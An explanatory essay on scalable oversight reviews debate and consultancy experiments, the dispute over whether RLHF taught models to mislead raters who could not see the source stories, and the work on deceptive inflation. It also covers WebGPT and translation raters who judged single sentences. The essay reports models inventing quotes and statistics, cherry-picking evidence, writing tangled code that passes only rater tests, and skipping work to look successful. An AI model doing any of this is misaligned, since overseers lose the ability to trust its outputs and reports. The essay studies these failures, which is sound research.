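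Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each mistake. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence in the story, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. Each protocol produced only about 25 mistakes, so these percentages are rough.

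Some of the judges restricted themselves. They decided when to end a session, and their score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. In a quarter of the mistaken debates the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8% the judge had changed their mind and stopped at once, so nobody could reply to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in both situations. The charge for a round was small, about what a judge gains by going from 80% to 83% sure of the right answer, and the average round of debate was worth more than that.

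The scores also show how little judges gained from consultancies. A judge who declares the answers equally likely and leaves at once scores −1. Human consultancies averaged −1.24, so these judges would have scored better by not listening. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall, but confident mistakes also cancelled out nearly all the benefit of being right 74% of the time. A judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 when right and −3.3 when wrong. Debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than leaving at once.

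The study also used GPT-4 as debater and consultant, again with human judges. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies, and dishonest AI consultants fooled them only 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being bad at deception, so the result reflects what models could do in 2023 and is a poor guide to consultancy with better models.

### What happens when the experts get more persuasive

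Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories from the judge but used AI experts throughout, mostly GPT-4-Turbo. To make an expert more persuasive, they had the model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. This choice doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the method resembles RLHF when raters can't tell which answer is right.

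Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, in a separate run with fewer questions. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words, with 150 for each debater's argument or 300 for each consultant's. This cap kept the amount of text equal and removed length as a cue. AI judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse. Human judges seem to have been less sensitive to length. Their accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across several earlier runs, one of which compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300.

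With AI judges, accuracy fell when consultants were more persuasive but rose when debaters were. Khan and colleagues think that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, so consultants had the most room to improve when defending wrong ones. In debates, the methods that made models more persuasive helped the debater with the right answer more, presumably because the story contained better material for that side and the opponent could attack bad arguments. Consistent with this, human judges in a smaller test were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models.

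RLHF also selects for persuasiveness. An opponent who can read the same story might make that pressure useful, at least while the debater arguing for the correct answer keeps its advantage.

### A weak judge by design

Both teams hid the stories to simulate future supervisors who can't check what an AI system knows, not to protect anyone. A person who hasn't read the story is an easy stand-in for such a supervisor. The teams' results therefore measure how much judges lose by not seeing the text and how much of that loss an opposing debater recovers.

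| Accuracy (%) | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

The "about 50" reflects where judges started, since nearly all of them began close to 50-50. The 89% comes from the QuALITY readers, because neither study had human judges read the whole story. For the students, adding an opponent raised accuracy by 10 points over consultancy and left it about 8.5 points below the ceiling. For the AI judges, it raised accuracy by 22 points but left it almost 17 points below the ceiling. In the human part of Khan and colleagues' study, the remaining gap might be tiny or more than 10 points, depending on how well the judges would have done if they had read the story.

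None of this tests whether hiding the text protects a judge. That would require another group of judges, who could read the whole story while a dishonest expert tried to mislead them. By the break-even rule, hiding the story from the students would have been worthwhile only if such an expert could lower a fully informed judge's accuracy from about 92.5% to below 84%, or below 74% in consultancy. That seems hard to do to a judge who can look up the disputed passage, although a very long or technical text would give the expert more chances.

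Hiding the story from judges probably made manipulation more likely to succeed, besides making honest mistakes harder to catch. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant quoted passages that fit the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it, a tactic that works only on someone who can't read the story.

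Verified quotes limit the damage, but they guarantee only that the words are genuine, and a genuine quote can mislead out of context. They are still essential to the design. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

### Hiding the arguments instead

If quotes from the text give the judge evidence, while much of the advocacy gives only cues about whom to believe, it might be better to hide the arguments and keep the quotes. Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI judge. Accuracy was lowest when the judge saw arguments without quotes, higher with both, and highest with quotes alone. Any free text helped the expert arguing for the wrong answer. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find it unnatural to judge from a bare list of quotes. In a survey of the human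 judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on the quotes.

Two earlier experiments with people suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story. Some saw only the story, some also saw short passages that writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the story, the passages and the writers' arguments. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

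In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) allowed judges five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. With the story and the passages, 74.8% of answers were right and 17.1% were wrong. With arguments added, 72.8% were right and 20.4% were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. A second round of counter-arguments didn't help either. When the researchers changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without arguments. Encouraging judges to abstain reduced errors more than hiding the arguments did, but it left about a fifth to a quarter of the questions unanswered.

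In these experiments, seeing passages picked for both answers may help the judge more than the back-and-forth of a debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using an AI judge and small AI experts that they had trained on the hidden-text design. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. It reached 75% when the judge read both consultants' cases side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's case, and 77% with a debate in which each side could answer the other.

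So seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, and at most two came from refutation. Debates with only one turn, where refutation is impossible, did as well as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues allow that their debaters may have been bad at refuting. Skilled human debaters might gain more from replying, but the basic benefit of debate seems to be that it corrects for one-sided selection. A judge who hears one consultant is in much the same position as Enke's participants, who were missing some of the numbers, and a second expert has a reason to supply what the first left out.

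This suggests a simpler safeguard than a full debate for a rater who can't read everything. One system could pick the best passages for approving an output, and another the best passages against. This would still fail when no short passage is enough to make the case, which was also the problem with the film reviews. In 26% of Khan and colleagues' debates that ended in the wrong answer, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes.

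### When the judge can see everything

Debate's good record could come from hiding the text, since judges who can't read the story are bound to learn something from two experts who have. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared tasks with and without a hidden text, using AI models as judges. With a hidden text, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering without help. But every judge did best when it could read the text, and the researchers concluded that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model".

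On questions about mathematics, logic, code and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that AI judges of hidden-text debates did best after one or two rounds. Limiting rounds in debate therefore does little harm to AI judges' performance, whereas some human judges in the student debates made mistakes because they stopped too soon.

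Kenton and colleagues also question the comparison with consultancy. Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half of the time makes consultancy look bad, because a real system is often right. When they counted only the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, consultancy was more accurate than debate on the hidden-text tasks. The consultant chose correctly 88% of the time on those tasks, and judges tended to believe it. In debates, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly but somewhat worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly. If a system is usually right, the additional correct answers that judges reject in debates can outnumber the additional wrong answers they catch.

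Judges who can see the evidence but not understand it are a harder case, and probably a more realistic one. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which non-programmers had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could see the code and search the web. Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in 80% of the debates in both pilots, and in 100% of the consultancies in the first pilot and 90% in the second. The researchers dropped the project because the models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, couldn't argue well for wrong answers. One judge caught a consultant insisting that 14 is less than 5. The researchers rightly don't treat this as evidence against debate, since testing whether debate protects judges requires an expert who can deceive them. Both models date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and a current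 model would be much less likely to give itself away like that.

Judges who already have an opinion are another hard case, one that debates about science fiction stories don't test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. The AI experts, all GPT-4o, could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

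Judges' average accuracy barely changed under consultancy because two large shifts cancelled out. By the researchers' session counts, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. The consultant moved judges about equally far in either direction, so its arguments worked mostly as cues. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among skeptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was small and could be due to chance.

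*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest new experiment with human judges. The researchers ran several protocols with 507 people in all and used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies, as the expert. There was no hidden text, and the questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One asked whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

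Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The result favors debate, but 57.6% is not far above guessing and is well below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-text studies. The topics, judges and word limits also differ between the studies, so the lack of verified quotes can't explain the whole gap. The debate group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. In a pool of judgments made after debates, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

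AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hiding the story from the judge guarantees the debaters this advantage, so experiments that do so probably show debate at its best. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes that guarantee and lets the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer, which is closer to what a rater sees.

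## A model trained by a grader that could not see the evidence

The debate experiments mostly test how well judges do with models that have already been trained. In RLHF, the grader's judgments also train the model, which can learn to exploit whatever the grader fails to see. A 2024 experiment seemed to show that ordinary RLHF had taught models to exploit human raters in this way. The dispute that followed was largely about the training setup, in which the grader had never seen the stories the answers were about.

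### More approval, same accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes models more misleading when nobody intends it. Most earlier studies had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer two-choice questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers, and another to write programs for APPS, a collection of coding problems. Both tasks have an answer key, which for APPS is a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

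Automatic graders supplied the rewards during training. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on verdicts from the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments and one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, they first watched people check code. Those people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

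Human raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 freelancers got the question, the full text and the model's argument, and had three minutes to judge. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
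| Stories, reward model based on Khan and colleagues' judges | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points for stories and 18.3 percentage points for programs (the paper's abstract gives these as percentages), a relative rise of about 60% in each case. These rates cover only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

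Wen and colleagues focus on false acceptances, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of false rejections. The number of approvals minus the number of correct outputs equals false acceptances minus false rejections, and the total number of errors is their sum. If correctness stayed exactly flat, training added about 11, 8 and 14 false acceptances per 100 outputs in the three setups, in the order of the table, while false rejections rose by about 5, fell by about 1, and stayed the same. So raters accepted many more bad outputs, with almost no drop in false rejections to offset them.

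Raters worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But three minutes is a severe limit for a text of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), which most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage more time would have prevented.

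The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the stories, the models invented more plausible statistics and quotes than before, picked genuine passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and stopped contradicting themselves within an argument. The programs became more tangled, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests, which the programs now tended to pass. One of these programs passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy for raters to find.

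Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which the reward came from the answer key. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less. But on the stories, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing arguments often left raters unsure. Wen and colleagues counted unsure raters as not approving, so some right answers presumably went unapproved. Training against an answer key makes a model more accurate, but a hurried person may still be unable to tell when it is right.

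### The stories that the grader never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on this work. When they reran the training on the stories with the general reward model, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question, so they read the code.

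Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model had received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could judge the answers only by how the argument sounded, and it couldn't check whether quotes were real. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a page, because the code cut off the rest. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to make its arguments sound right, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

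Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both the grader and the model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, because Llama 2 can't take in such long texts. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering, and the grader's new instructions told it which quotes were verified. Accuracy now rose together with reward, from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in their appendix goes from 36% to 70%, apparently because the model at first often ran out of space before giving an answer.)

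Too many things had changed at once to credit the stories alone, so they ran an ablation, a test that removes one component and keeps the rest. They kept the new model and instructions but hid the story from the grader again and shortened it for the model.

| Setup | Story text for the grader | Story text for the model | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
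| Original, Llama 2 | None | First 482 tokens | About 50% | Yes |
| Repaired, Llama 3.1 | All | All | 72% | No |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 | None | Cut short | Near chance | No |

Without the stories, accuracy fell back to about chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. If that pattern had been "entirely due" to the missing text, as Chandna and colleagues state, removing the text again should have brought it back. The new model or the new instructions must have made some difference. Chandna and colleagues, who had little computing time, didn't test which.

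The ablation also offers little comfort to people who worry about blind graders. If reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the model is learning to raise its reward without being right more often. It might be learning to argue more persuasively for its guesses, or just to use the right format. Only human raters could show whether the outputs had become more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not test the reward model based on Khan and colleagues' judges, although they see no reason it would avoid the problem, since neither its training data nor its inputs included the stories.

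Another limitation is that they changed what the grader saw and what the model saw together, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 72% came from a grader that could check answers and how much from a model that could read the story. Scalable oversight is mostly concerned with a case neither team tried, where the model has read everything and the grader hasn't. Such a model could find the right answer, but would still be rewarded only for convincing the grader. The consultants who misled Khan and colleagues' AI judges were in roughly that position, except that they had to defend an assigned answer. A model in training can choose the answer that is easier to defend, which may often be the right one.

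The answer-key run comes closest to separating the two kinds of blindness. It probably used the same shortened stories and so changed only the grader. The humans who judged its outputs were misled much less, which suggests that the grader's flaws mattered, although a grader with the answer key is much better than one who has only read the story.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code did cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limit programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the grader's limitation was realistic, since it ran two easy tests, as hurried people do, and the critics themselves doubted that the cuts explained most of the effect. However, only ten people rated the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

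### Is a blind grader realistic?

The original team replied that the missing text was part of the design. Real raters don't have time to check a long source for every answer, so a grader without the source stands in for them. The first author added that Khan and colleagues' judges hadn't read the stories either. The team also pointed out that software for this kind of training often truncates texts, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They had never instructed the models to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and they still described the effect as unintended.

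Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate studies had verified quotes, and often an opposing debater, to make up for the missing text. They also object that the paper never mentions that the stories were missing and presents its setup as standard practice. That objection seems right, because readers would have assumed that the grader could see the stories.

The reply describes a real problem, but it treats a rater with little time as equivalent to one with no access to the story. A rater with three minutes and the story can look up a suspicious quote. If raters do this even occasionally, the model sometimes loses approval for inventing a quote, and training can discourage invention. A grader without the text cannot check quotes, so it never penalizes invention. The experiment therefore trained the models under a much harsher restriction than its human raters faced, and probably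 overstates what a model would have learned from three-minute raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, but they dispute how much this experiment reveals about the size of the effect.

### What training does with a blind spot

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, approach the problem mathematically. Their rater sees only part of what a system did, forms beliefs about the rest, and scores the system's work by its expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF then treats the scores as if the rater had seen everything. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, let o(s) be the part of it that the rater sees, and let B(s′ | o(s)) be the probability that the rater then assigns to some sequence s′. To the rater, the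 events appear to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

Given enough feedback, training finds the behavior with the highest average apparent value, J_obs, when it should find the one with the highest average true value, J. Lang and colleagues split the difference between these averages into two errors. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. So for any behavior,

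$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}.$$

Suppose training replaces the truly best behavior with one that only looks best. Apparent value goes up and true value goes down, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. This argument proves the paper's main theorem, which assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The paper defines deceptive inflation as a rise in both overestimation and apparent value, meaning the rater has become more mistaken in the system's favor. It defines overjustification as a fall in both underestimation and true value, meaning the system gives up too much true value to make its good work visible. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

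In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install Python and then an add-on called NumPy. The rater sees only a log. By default, the NumPy installer writes to the log only if it fails, so an empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The agent can also request a detailed log, which shows that the installation worked but is a nuisance to read. Suppose installation works half the time, and success with the default log is worth 5 points, a logged failure −1, success with the detailed log 4, and skipping NumPy 0. Installing with the default log is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points on average.

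The value a rater assigns to an empty log depends on how they interpret it. A trusting rater who is 90% sure it means success values it at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, while a suspicious rater who thinks success is only 10% likely values it at 0.5 points.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, trusting rater | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
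| Installs with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting rater trains the agent to skip the work, since that always leaves an empty log and never risks a visible failure. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the result by 4.5 points. It also counts as overjustification, because the rater would have slightly underestimated the quiet installation, and that underestimate disappears. The suspicious rater trains the agent to produce the detailed log, which is overjustification alone and loses half a point each time. Training favors skipping the work when the rater is more than 30% sure that an empty log means success, and the detailed log when the rater is less sure. No level of trust makes training choose quiet installation, because skipping always looks better to the rater.

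In this example, hiding the state of the computer is enough to make training favor the agent that does nothing, even though there is no persuasive argument and nobody is trying to deceive. The break-even rule treats the success rate of manipulation as fixed, but in training, the restriction can determine which misleading behavior is rewarded.

Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater reasoned ideally and knew exactly how the agent behaves. That rater would know that this agent always skips NumPy and would score an empty log accordingly. People rating an AI system in training don't know exactly how it behaves, and what an empty log means changes as the system changes.

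Developers could instead give the training algorithm a model of what the rater sees and believes, so that it can correct the feedback accordingly. In four small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs were known exactly, this correction led to the best behavior three times. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the right behavior. The feedback was also insufficient in the simulation where the correction failed. There, the agent could hide its error messages, and no statistical correction can recover what a rater thinks of two outcomes that look identical. Using this method with real people would also require a precise model of what each of them believes, which nobody has.

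### Rating from quotes that the model picked

Much of what a real rater sees comes from the model itself. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions at length. While browsing, the model saved passages as references, and the software accepted a passage only if it appeared on the page. Raters then compared two answers to the same question, each with its references. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and the final reward model used around 16,000 of them.

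Raters judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They didn't have to find out whether it was true. OpenAI's researchers chose this standard because independent research would have been difficult and subjective. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is right, and raters agree with one another more often. The standard worked by the usual measures, with people preferring the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

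But a supported answer isn't necessarily true, and the researchers wrote that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that raters will find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in the model's habit of accepting whatever a question assumed. When someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, the model drew on an unreliable source and answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions, and suggested debate as a remedy.

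WebGPT's raters knew the quotes they saw were real, whereas the reward model in the story experiment couldn't tell whether a quote existed. The only way left to mislead the raters was to select quotes misleadingly. Such selection also got false claims past Ought's judges, but here a model trained on the verdicts could learn which selections work. Nakano and colleagues didn't measure how often their raters approved a false claim because of well-chosen quotes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

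Nakano and colleagues warned that citations also make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. They hid the citations in one comparison, between WebGPT's answers and the most popular answers on the discussion site Reddit, which rarely cite anything. New raters, who were asked to check doubtful claims with a search engine, preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, so the appeal of those answers didn't depend only on looking well sourced. Hiding the references and letting raters search for themselves took away the model's control over the evidence, but it also brought back the slow and subjective research that the references were meant to avoid.

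A model that can write to the web could go further and create the evidence. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If a model did this once by accident and got a high score, training would probably reinforce it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. An agent that can fill in forms and publish text doesn't have that limit.

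### When the model reports on its own work

Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on what the system says about it. They leave aside the harder case, in which the system's own account shapes what the rater sees, and give the example of an AI that manages someone's savings and tells the owner the savings are growing when they are shrinking. A rater who reads only an agent's closing summary is in the owner's position. Even with an ordinary chatbot, users who click thumbs up or thumbs down usually haven't seen the web pages that the answer draws on, and companies may train on those clicks.

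Lang and colleagues mention, among other remedies, combining many cheap ratings from a partial view with some expensive ones from a full view. The NumPy example shows roughly how many full views that might take. Suppose a trusting rater inspects the computer itself in a share c of cases, and training simply averages the scores. Skipping NumPy then appears to be worth 4.5(1 − c), and quiet installation 1.75 + 0.25c. Quiet installation, the honest option, scores higher only if c is above about 58%, and inspecting that often would defeat the purpose of a cheap rating. If the rater also deducts 20 points whenever an inspection finds an empty log and no NumPy, the required share falls to about 11%. Rare inspections can therefore be enough if the penalty for getting caught is large and the agent can't tell in advance which cases the rater will inspect.

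## Translations judged one sentence at a time

When a model trains against a grader who can't see some of the evidence, it is hard to tell how much harm comes from the missing evidence and how much from the model exploiting its absence. Machine translation shows the effect of missing evidence alone, because translation systems don't argue for their output or choose what raters see, and the researchers who hid most of the text from raters did so largely to save money.

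For most of the history of machine translation, systems translated one sentence at a time and researchers had people rate them the same way. A rater scored the translation of one sentence, then of another from a different place. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) gives two reasons for this practice. First, rating whole articles costs more per data point, since an eight-sentence article yields one data point instead of eight. Second, a system that ignores the surrounding sentences can produce a coherent article only by luck, and researchers didn't want luck to affect the scores.

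In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft compared their translation system with professional translators on Chinese news. Bilingual crowd workers scored English translations of single sentences from 0 to 100. The average scores for the machine and human translations didn't differ significantly, and the team announced that its system had reached "human parity".

### The same articles, read whole

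Läubli and colleagues suspected that the human translations were still better and that raters couldn't tell from single sentences. They took Microsoft's human and machine translations and recruited professional translators who averaged almost 14 years of experience. Each rater saw two versions of a text, without knowing which was the machine's, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Each judged 104 sentences in random order and 50 whole articles. Four raters compared accuracy of meaning with the Chinese original in front of them, and four compared fluency from the English alone.

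| Question | Text shown | Ratings | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 208 | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | p = 0.244 |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 200 | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | p < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 208 | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | p < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 200 | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | p < 0.001 |

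The sign test drops ties and tests whether the remaining votes could have split as they did by chance. On accuracy, raters showed no significant preference when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. On fluency, they preferred the human translation in both cases, and the machine translation received fewer votes on whole articles than on single sentences, with a matching increase in ties.

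The evidence is thinner than it looks in the table. The 208 sentence ratings in each row come from only two raters, because Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence ratings of anyone who had also rated the articles those sentences came from. On accuracy, the two remaining raters favored the machine translation by 103 to 86 on sentences and the human translation by 49 to 36 on articles, so the shift isn't just a difference between raters. If the discarded ratings are included, the sentence votes are 184 for the human translation and 179 for the machine, which still looks like parity but makes the effect of context smaller.

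Raters also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for accuracy on sentences and 0.13 on articles. For fluency, it was 0.13 on sentences and 0.32 on articles. At this length, reading whole articles didn't make agreement noticeably worse. The raters didn't seem careless. The researchers had scrambled the words in one version of some items, and the raters failed to reject only 1 of 40 scrambled articles and 5 of 128 scrambled sentences.

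### A festival with two names

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, give examples of what the sentence raters were missing. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, the machine wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next, while the human translator used the same name both times. A fluency rater who sees only the second sentence has no particular reason to suspect that the name is wrong. In another article, the machine gave one app three different names. In a third, it wrote "his family" about a female Olympic shooter, because the Chinese phrase contains no pronoun to indicate her sex.

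In each case, the evidence that a sentence is mistranslated is elsewhere in the article. The system translated each sentence separately, so it was prone to the mistakes that raters who also saw only one sentence at a time couldn't catch.

Inconsistent names are probably only part of the explanation. One of the researchers, a native speaker of both languages, checked 150 sentences in context without knowing whether a machine or a human had translated them. She or he found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the human's. Only 12 machine sentences and 6 human ones had errors in the category for problems that show up only in a wider context, while 85 and 51 had wrong words. Context also seems to help readers notice when a plausible word is wrong.

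This count also helps test whether the human translation is better, which Läubli and colleagues had assumed from the start. Preferring the human translation is a better judgment only if that translation is better. One person's count, even a blind one, isn't conclusive, but it doesn't depend on the raters' votes.

Nobody was manipulating these raters, so by the break-even rule, hiding the article could only do harm. The harm grows as systems improve. A poor system makes visible errors in almost every sentence, so raters can rank it without context. Once a system writes good sentences, a larger share of its remaining errors can't be seen in a single sentence.

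Showing raters more context doesn't always widen the gap between human and machine translation. Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second human translation, which an editor had revised heavily for fluency. Its lead over the machine on accuracy was 12 percentage points when raters saw single sentences and 9 when they saw whole articles. The revised translation left out meaningful words in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine. Raters could spot an omission without the rest of the article because they could see the source sentence, unlike the judges in Ought's film-review test, who overlooked missing evidence.

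### How much context is enough

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs large rating campaigns that much of the field relies on. In 2018 its raters scored one system above a human translator from English to Czech. In 2019 WMT gave raters more context, and they scored the human significantly higher than the same system. Läubli and colleagues report that the human's lead in standardized scores was 11 to 22% when raters scored sentences alone and 24% when they scored sentences with the document in view, then rose most, to 39%, when they scored the whole document.

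Skilled raters may need only a little context to favor a human translation over a machine's. In a separate experiment by Läubli and colleagues, raters saw one sentence at a time, along with the Chinese sentences just before and after it. Two professional translators ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's system, but three language-technology researchers, all native speakers of Chinese, did not. With so few raters, this is only suggestive, and raters could also draw on their memory of earlier sentences because they saw them in the original order.

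Long documents are tiring, however, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, the organizers were concerned about fatigue, so they limited documents to 12 source sentences and divided longer stories into pieces that they treated as separate documents. A rater can still catch a festival that changes its name from one sentence to the next, but not a character whose name changes ten pages later, unless the same rater happens to get both pieces and remembers the earlier name. The organizers don't present the limit as an estimate of how much context a good judgment needs.

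### Showing the document but scoring the paragraph

For the other language pairs in 2025, raters saw several segments of a document at once, each usually about a paragraph long. For speech they also saw the video, and for social media a screenshot of the conversation. They marked errors as minor or major and then scored each segment from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA).

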